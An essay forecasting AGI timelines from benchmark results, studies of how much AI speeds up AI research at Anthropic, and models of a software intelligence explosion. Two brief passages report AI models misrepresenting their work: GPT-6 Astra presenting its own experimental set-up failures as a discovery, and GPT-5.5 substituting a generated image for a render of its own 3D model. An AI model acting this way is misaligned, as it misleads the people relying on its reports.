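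Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that, in the early attempts, about 46% of the failed projects were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. (Some had more than one problem.) A careful agent can learn to check for missing files, but poor quality is harder to fix. When Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring, the result looked far better than earlier models' attempts until one examined the prongs holding the stone. When asked for a realistic picture of its own 3D model of a bathroom, GPT-5.5 instead used an image generator to make a better-looking bathroom.

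On METR's software tasks, models do worse as tasks get longer, but on these freelance projects they did not. The models still could not do some work that takes a skilled person little time, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game in real time. They took minutes to do other work that takes people hours, including some digital art. A long time horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of how well models do the other kinds of work listed.

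The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out work that involves dealing with clients, such as tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to appear. It also leaves out back-end programming, which AI does well, because the evaluators could not easily judge it on their website. The overall score could therefore be too low or too high for remote work as a whole.

GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in September 2025, makes AI look much more capable. Experts in 44 occupations compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half the comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71%.

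The results of the two tests can both be correct. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval shows models near human level at kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Their index tests whole projects. An architect's assistant who writes excellent emails but can't draw a usable floor plan would do well on GDPval and badly on the index. GDPval is good evidence that AI can help in a wide range of jobs, which is enough to sell many subscriptions, but AGI would also have to be able to complete whole projects.

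Researchers at MIT FutureTech covered an even wider range of work by having workers judge AI's attempts at thousands of text-based tasks from their own occupations. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, AI's estimated success rate rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to about 65% in the autumn of 2025. The gains were spread across many kinds of work, as one would expect if AI were becoming general.

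Commenting on Schubert's essay, Yarrow Bouchard raised two good objections to the study. Work that was only above average received full marks, so the scores can't show whether AI matches the best people. The researchers also put all the relevant information into each prompt, whereas in most jobs, finding out what is relevant is part of the work.

### Giving AI the context of a new employee

Epoch AI tried to include that part by testing models on its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes choosing tasks that people really do, seeing how well AI does them and repeating the test regularly. In the first attempt, in February 2026, AI failed every task that the researcher Anson Ho gave it.

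The expanded version used eleven tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new hire, and one attempt at each task without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers still counted this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

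For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the length limit on their responses too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. A reader who didn't check the set-up would have been misled about the models' abilities, however good the rest of the report was.

A model can meet most requirements and still finish very little acceptable work. If a task has *n* requirements and the model meets each one independently with probability *p*, it meets them all with probability

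$$p^n$$

If a task has ten requirements, a model that meets each one 65% of the time would produce acceptable work only about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement it would succeed 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, and some matter more than others. But the arithmetic is a reason for caution in both directions, since AI could improve for years without finishing many tasks and then quite suddenly become able to finish most of them.

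The list of tasks that AI fails at Epoch has begun to shrink. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but the average score then understates progress.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch is one research organisation, which is a small sample of the economy, and its staff do unusually open-ended work. Still, research and data analysis are close to what AI developers train models to do, so most other professions are unlikely to be much easier for AI.

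Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, was more generous about Fable 5.2. Mollick called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are very uneven. That description is fair, but such a system falls well short of AGI in the ordinary sense.

### What the results in mathematics add

In 2026, AI solved famous mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Nobody could have trained it to copy the answers, so it can do more than imitate routine work, despite its low scores on freelance projects.

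One of these problems, which carries a Millennium Prize, concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces that hold atomic nuclei together. OpenAI's AI produced a 1,147-page written proof, which the company had not released by mid-November, and a version that a computer can check line by line. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version. People still have a role because a proof checker can confirm that every step follows, but not that the formal statement matches the problem physicists cared about.

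These results should make us doubt any argument that AI lacks originality or can't sustain a long chain of reasoning. They are weaker evidence about the breadth of AI's abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee compares models on subject-specific versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The gap is small, and much of what helps with one subject may help with the other. But a computer can check much of the work in both subjects.

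Most professional work has no equivalent of a proof checker. The Center for AI Safety tried to build one for the freelance projects, using an AI agent that opened the files and judged whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted the agent until its overall success rate for older models matched the rate people gave, then used it on newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25%. Even if the agent accepted every project that people did, people had rejected about two-thirds of the projects it accepted.

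A developer who used such a judge to train a model would often reward bad work that looked good. An agent that used it to check its own work would often stop too early. This may be one reason AI can prove theorems that no person could and still fail to make a decent advertisement.

AI may still learn such work. The flawed judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, and a critic agent improved the freelance work. The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed largely because AI is still poor at operating professional software, a skill developers can train. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer programs, in about half the time GPT-5.6 Sol took to score 65.7%.

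Getting better at using software would help an AI notice that a 3D model is malformed, but it would help much less with a school curriculum, whose quality might not be clear for years. Success in mathematics would not show whether AI can develop good judgement in fields where nobody can quickly tell it that it was wrong.

### Learning on the job

A good employee is more useful after six months than on the first day because they have learned which colleague knows the old software, what the client means by "soon" and which of their own habits cause trouble. An AI model's internal settings normally stay fixed while customers use it, so it can keep what it learns only in notes or in the text it is currently working with.

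Epoch AI had models play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, over and over to see whether they improved with practice. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that they learned from experience.

GPT-6 Astra, which came out that autumn, has done much better at learning within a single session. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which an agent has to work out for itself how each one works and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, despite a lower effort setting.

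The large difference suggests that some of the apparent inability to learn is bad memory, which is partly a problem with the software around the model, so this gap looks easier to close than it did in July. But neither test covers getting better at a job over several months, which is very different from working out the rules of a small puzzle. On a job, the useful lessons are scattered among thousands of irrelevant events, and some of them turn out to be wrong.

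Long video games fall somewhere in between. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, so the models' training data probably included a lot of advice about it. GPT-6 Astra did reasonably well at the 2026 sequel, winning 35% of runs on the hardest setting, but top human players, who have practised the game, win about 95%.

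Few definitions of AGI mention learning on the job, but most require something like it in practice. A system can hardly do virtually all cognitive work as well as a capable person if it stays a beginner in every job that rewards experience. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has a little more leeway because it gets three months to prepare, and retraining during that time might replace some of what a person would learn at work.

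### Physical work

None of the tests above includes physical work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded even local photography, because someone has to go there with a camera.

The clearest commercial progress is in driving. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) quotes a warning from Uber that robotaxis could mean less work for many drivers in the long run. But driving is a single skill, and a robotaxi can't carry a passenger's suitcase upstairs. Its success is only weak evidence that a robot will soon be able to repair a sink in a house it has never seen. AI's success with mathematical proofs is weaker evidence still, because a robot also needs working hands and has to learn in the physical world, where practice can't be sped up and mistakes can do damage.

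Whether slow progress in robotics matters for an AGI forecast depends on the definition of AGI. AGI in the ordinary sense and Top-Expert-Dominating AI don't require physical skill, while OpenAI's charter leaves the question open. Full automation of every occupation clearly requires it, as does the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario for 2030. Someone who expects AGI in the ordinary sense by 2030 could reasonably expect those last two milestones much later, and slow progress in robotics would be no reason to change the 2030 forecast.

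## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The speed of AI research determines how soon better models arrive, and sales don't measure it because they reflect what customers do with finished models. If AI makes its own developers faster, AGI could come sooner even if sales never grow. Developers also use new models internally before selling them, so research can speed up well before revenue rises.

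People measure this speed-up in several ways that give very different numbers. Some count *code written*, the amount of software a company adds. Others measure *engineers' speed*, or how much faster a person finishes a programming task with AI. A third measure is *researchers' output*, the amount of useful research each person gets done, including work that involves no programming. A fourth is the *pace of model improvement*, which depends on computing power as well as on people. A company could write eight times as much code while its models improved only slightly faster than before.

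### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose a research project takes ten hours, half of it coding and half of it reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI makes coding eight times faster, the coding takes about 38 minutes, but everything else still takes five hours. The researcher finishes the project only 1.8 times as fast. In general, if coding is a share *β* of the work and becomes *g* times faster,

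$$\text{speed-up of the whole} = \frac{1}{(1 - \beta) + \beta / g}$$

Even if coding took no time, a researcher who used to spend half the day on it would work only twice as fast. If coding was a third of the work, as Narayanan estimates for software engineers, making it eight times faster would speed up the whole job by a factor of 1.4.

Computing power is a further limit, because a researcher who designs an experiment in half the time still needs chips to run it on. Kwa (2026) cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt:

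$$\text{speed-up of research} = U^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

Here *U* is the increase in researchers' output and *K* is the increase in computing power. If coding became eight times faster, researchers would work 1.8 times as fast, but with the same chips as before, research would be only about 40% faster.

That may be too pessimistic, because the calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work. When code is easy to produce, a team can write more of it to replace some of the thinking, for example by testing four versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which one to test.

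### Trials with and without AI

The most careful measurements are of how fast engineers work. In the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but they thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

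This result is a lasting reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. But it is poor evidence of how much AI speeds up work in late 2026, because the trial ended before coding agents became reliable enough to drive the surge in AI sales.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast, while the new recruits took 4% less time. Both intervals include no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits.

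The researchers don't trust these estimates, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

A trial can greatly understate how much AI speeds up developers if they leave out the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five take nine hours each and the other five take two. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, making the developer about 1.8 times as fast. But if the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI helps least, the trial will find that AI saves just 10% of the time.

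Other problems made the data worse. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken them. The researchers concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than they had measured, but they couldn't tell how much larger. The trial also missed many of the most enthusiastic AI users, who are probably the developers most like the staff of an AI company.

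### Asking people how much AI helps

A survey can include people who refuse to work without AI, but it relies on their opinions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed. The median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x.

AI can speed up tasks by more than it increases the value of the work, because it encourages people to do things that were previously not worth the trouble. A researcher might use it to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but the project may have been fine without the display. For AI research, an increase in value matters more than an increase in speed.

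Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who had answered tenfold or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see published work from two of them and judged that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random.

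Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in output in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that it would be better for an outside organisation to question employees and managers. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged its staff survey to be weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. The fourfold median is therefore believable as a report of how people felt, but it does not measure how much more research they did.

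### What Anthropic's own figures count

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That figure does not measure how much time anyone saved. If engineers spent as long checking Claude's code as they used to spend writing their own, they would be no faster even if Claude wrote all of it.

In September, Anthropic also published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used Claude models to rate how far AI had automated each piece of work. Those ratings may be biased in Claude's favor, but a constant bias would not explain such a large rise in six months.

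If the 26% took no human time and AI did nothing for the rest, the work overall would go about 1.35 times as fast. Time spent on supervision would lower that number, but Claude's help with work it doesn't lead would raise it. The figure also doesn't measure how important the automated work was. A team could automate a quarter of its tasks and still wait just as long for the few decisions that the rest of the work depends on.

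Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate researchers' output from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021–2024. If every project needed a fixed mix of work, half of it coding, even instant coding could at most have doubled the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. Since code per contributor rose eightfold, Anthropic's staff must have found uses for much more code per project.

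Kwa's simplest model assumes that each doubling of code raises research output by the same percentage. If *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time people spent coding before AI, researchers' output rises by a factor of

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With eight times the code, output rises 2.8-fold if coding was half of the work (*β* = 1/2) and doubles if coding was a third (*β* = 1/3).

Kwa then varied how well extra code could replace other kinds of research work, and the answer hardly changed. If code is a poor replacement, people must have become extremely fast at coding to produce so much of it, and they spend most of the time they save on other things. If it is a good replacement, they now spend nearly all their time coding, so they need not have become as fast. These effects roughly cancel when the amount of code has risen about 7.4-fold, which happens to be close to eight.

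They don't cancel at other values. Anthropic's October filing put the daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. That figure has a different starting date from the eightfold one and may count different people, so code per person did not necessarily rise more than fivefold in a single quarter. But putting 45 into Kwa's equations shows how much the method depends on the number:

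| How well code replaces other research work | Output with 8 times the code | Output with 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 2.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 2.8-fold | 6.7-fold |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 2.9-fold | 12-fold |

All of these numbers count a line of code in 2026 as equal to one from before AI, which it probably isn't. In METR's early trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Some code is barely useful and exists only because it was so easy to produce. Some of Anthropic's code also improves products such as Claude Code, which may bring in customers without making the next model any better. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and half of the remaining code is worthless, then eight times the code is equivalent to only 2.7 times as much, and researchers' output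 would have risen by a factor of just 1.6.

Kwa considers these problems but thinks they would have to be very large to bring the true figure below two, and estimates about 2.5 from coding agents alone. One reason is that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then eight times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so a switch from people to models that write longer code can't explain most of the rise. This argument does less to rule out an increase in code that nobody needed. Kwa's estimate leaves out AI's help with the rest of research. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model's result would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

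### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of model improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these details.

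Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it calls AECI. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since then.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
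| Calculation that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic makes a year's worth of earlier progress in a little over six months. But the estimate depends heavily on the method, and at 1.1 times there would be almost no acceleration to explain. METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The index is also becoming less reliable as models approach the maximum scores on its component tests.

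Unreleased models also affect the estimate. METR did not test any of them, but it had their scores and could date each model from the day most employees were able to use it (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says these models make it hard to maintain that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate, as someone could argue from the public models alone. He reports that the most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

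### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

AI is not necessarily the cause of a faster pace. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability accelerated after developers learned to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have caused that acceleration without much help from AI. METR's earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so METR did not simply measure the same change again. But another new training method could have a similar effect.

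METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and describes this judgement as substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident, however, that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the reason. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of

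$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$$

Lifland and colleagues use the same figure in their forecasts.

METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it might soon. The speedup so far therefore comes mainly from people working with AI.

METR's reasons for the 80% are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove any confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

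There are decent reasons to give that judgement weight. Anthropic could remove evidence but had no control over METR's conclusions. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. The result also seems to have surprised the people best placed to predict it, so it deserves more trust than if it had confirmed their expectations. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

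But METR still depends on Anthropic's cooperation, and acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises the redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and safer.

All of METR's figures concern well-specified tasks, with clear goals and results that are fairly easy to judge. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it is unclear how far these figures apply to more complex real-world work. A model's rate of improvement could double in coding and mathematics but stay the same in designing buildings or managing long projects. Still, much of AI research is itself coding and testing, so progress on well-specified tasks directly affects how much AI can help with the next model.

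### What Anthropic said in August

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if automated research is plausibly the cause.

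In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said that the speed-up from AI was significant but had not doubled the pace. METR also read the private version, and Brinsa describes how the two differed. Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

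In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

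The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters to a company that has promised to act at 2, but it hardly matters for a forecast of AGI, because no available method can measure the pace nearly that precisely.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of model improvement, it must have much more than doubled researchers' output. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, says this is because progress depends on training computation as well as better algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes chips for experiments as well as researchers.

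Suppose that half of past progress came from better algorithms and half from more training computation. If the second half continues at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Suppose also that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in the search for algorithms. Researchers' output then has to rise by the square of three, or ninefold. For any speed-up *a* of overall progress, the required increase in output is

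$$U = (2a - 1)^2$$

With other reasonable assumptions, Cotra estimates that researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive to double the pace of progress. The requirement also grows over time, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra's rough guess is that Anthropic's researchers would now need to be about ten times as productive. That means something like each researcher living through ten working days for every day that passes outside. It is more than giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

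A tenfold increase is close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff have informally reported, and Cotra finds the match striking. But in 2025, people who were slower with AI believed they were faster, so agreement with self-reports is only weak evidence for the tenfold figure. Kwa's estimate, based on the amount of code, was only about 2.5-fold.

The two might both be right, because Kwa used figures from the spring and counted only AI's help with coding, while Anthropic's models had improved a great deal by the autumn. The uncertainty in METR's estimate could also explain the gap. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, researchers' output has to rise only 2.2-fold for the overall pace to reach 1.3 times the old one, which is slightly less than Kwa's estimate. A pace of 1.9 times requires about a sixfold rise, and a pace of three times requires almost an 18-fold rise.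 METR would not have been surprised by either 1.3 or three, and Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress that might have narrowed the range.

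## Would faster AI research bring AGI soon?

Faster research brings AGI closer even if the pace never rises again. If AGI were eight years away at Anthropic's old pace, permanently doubling that pace would bring it within four years. It could come much sooner if each new model speeds up work on the next, so that the pace keeps rising. The extreme case is a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better software keeps progress accelerating without extra chips or human researchers.

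### When does the loop speed up?

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1-\beta}L^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing. *L* is research effort, and *c* sets the overall speed. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly discoveries get harder as the software improves.

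While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. But suppose AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in step with *A*. With units chosen so that the two are equal, the formula becomes

$$\text{growth rate of } A = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth speeds up as *A* rises if *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. If *r* is below 1, the software still improves, but more and more slowly.

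Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. If *β* is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 22 months. The formula gives infinite efficiency after 45 months, so it no longer describes anything real by then. If *β* is instead 0.75, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the one before, so ten doublings take 50 months.

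The value of *r* matters much less over a few doublings. The first three take about eight and a half months in the faster case and ten in the slower one. If AGI were only three doublings away, it would arrive at nearly the same time whether or not an explosion followed.

### Is *r* above 1?

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers record how much stronger each update makes it and how many tests they ran to find the improvement. From this, Epoch AI estimates that *r* is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The central estimates for four other kinds of software are above 1, but each relies on a single average growth rate, and Epoch AI trusts the chess result more. Its estimate of *r* for the American economy as a whole is only about 0.25, so software research seems unusually productive.

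*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for language models in two ways. Measuring research effort by the number of published papers gives 1.89, but this count leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the image recognition work that strongly influenced one important part of the transformer's design. Measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025 gives about 0.96. This method also ignores outside research, and since academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, the true value may be higher.

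Tom Davidson and a co-author combined evidence of this kind in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusting it for shortages of computing power and for AI getting smarter as well as more numerous. Their median estimate is 1.2, and they think there is about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, once AI had fully automated the research.

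All these estimates treat a large number of weak researchers as a substitute for one very good one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore argues that an intelligence explosion requires AI both to get more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and to become able to do more of them. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. If only the range of tasks grows, the same chips have to cover more and more work.

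The second condition looks easier to meet. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI is taking over research tasks, and the central estimate is more than three times the required rate. The estimate for efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold.

| Estimate | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought, AI software | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
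| Ho and Whitfill, language models, from papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency only | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both of Tadepalli's conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew their inputs from the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and describe past rather than current AI development. The calculation also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. All these numbers leave it unclear whether *r* is above 1.

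Even if *r* is below 1, there could still be a very large burst of progress. Forethought expects full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast at first as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of eight. Ho and Whitfill estimate that software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. If progress starts at eight times that pace, and *λ* and *β* have the same values as before, the first year would bring about 19 years' worth of ordinary software progress with an *r* of 1.2, and about five years' worth with an *r* of 0.8. So the date of AGI may depend more on when AI can do the research, and on how much that speeds up progress at first, than on whether the loop sustains itself afterwards.

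### The November forecast

The AI Futures Project's forecast of November 10, 2026 is mostly about that first date. Lifland and colleagues started from METR's finding, which implies that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI does not speed up progress that much until five months later.

The result surprised Lifland and colleagues, who in August had published timelines only slightly shorter than their previous ones. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. They looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusions. One likely cause is that in December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for fully automated coding by three to five years, partly because it had come to expect less help from AI before that point.

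They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far AI has automated its research | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
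| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson, which assumes an explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The last method deserves the least trust. Its February date comes from the few runs that produced such a large speed-up, which the forecasters had considered very unlikely. When events differ this much from a model's predictions, the model may be wrong about something important, and filtering its runs doesn't fix that. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

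The straight-line method is more persuasive because it assumes little. It requires only that AI's research taste keep improving at its recent pace. It doesn't require *r* to be above 1 or any further acceleration. But METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, it alone would have raised the pace about 1.24-fold, and the recent pace would be a much weaker reason to expect 2027.

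All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, their nearest equivalent of AGI, will arrive before 2028. That would require general ability to follow within months of automated research.

Revenue did not cause this change. Growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue slowed sharply between the August and November updates, yet the forecast timelines became much shorter.

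### A shortage of chips and harder discoveries

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the input to AI research. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research output by only 26%. With *ε* as the share that comes from computing power, the condition for an explosion becomes

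$$(1 - \varepsilon) \times r > 1$$

An *ε* of two-thirds cuts every estimate to a third of its value. The 1.89 for language models falls to 0.63, and all of Ho and Whitfill's other estimates are also below 1. If extra researchers are an even worse substitute for experiments than this formula assumes, chips would eventually limit progress whatever the value of *r*.

This is a good argument against an explosion driven by software alone, but a weaker argument that AGI is far away, because the supply of chips is not fixed. Epoch AI thinks accelerating growth is likely if AI automates research while computing power keeps expanding. Forethought's estimate of 1.2 already includes an adjustment for scarce computing power, so dividing it by three as well would be a mistake.

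Time is a separate limit, because a new model takes weeks or months to train however clever its designers are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time for each pass around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without that. In the example with an *r* of 1.2, a doubling would still take 11 days once the software had become a billion times as efficient. A minimum loop time would therefore matter long after AGI, and probably not before it.

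Ramez Naam (2026) estimated in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where a loop sustains itself at 1, that puts today's loop at 0.1 to 0.2, below Forethought's range, though the two estimates may not measure quite the same thing. Naam argues that discoveries keep getting harder, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

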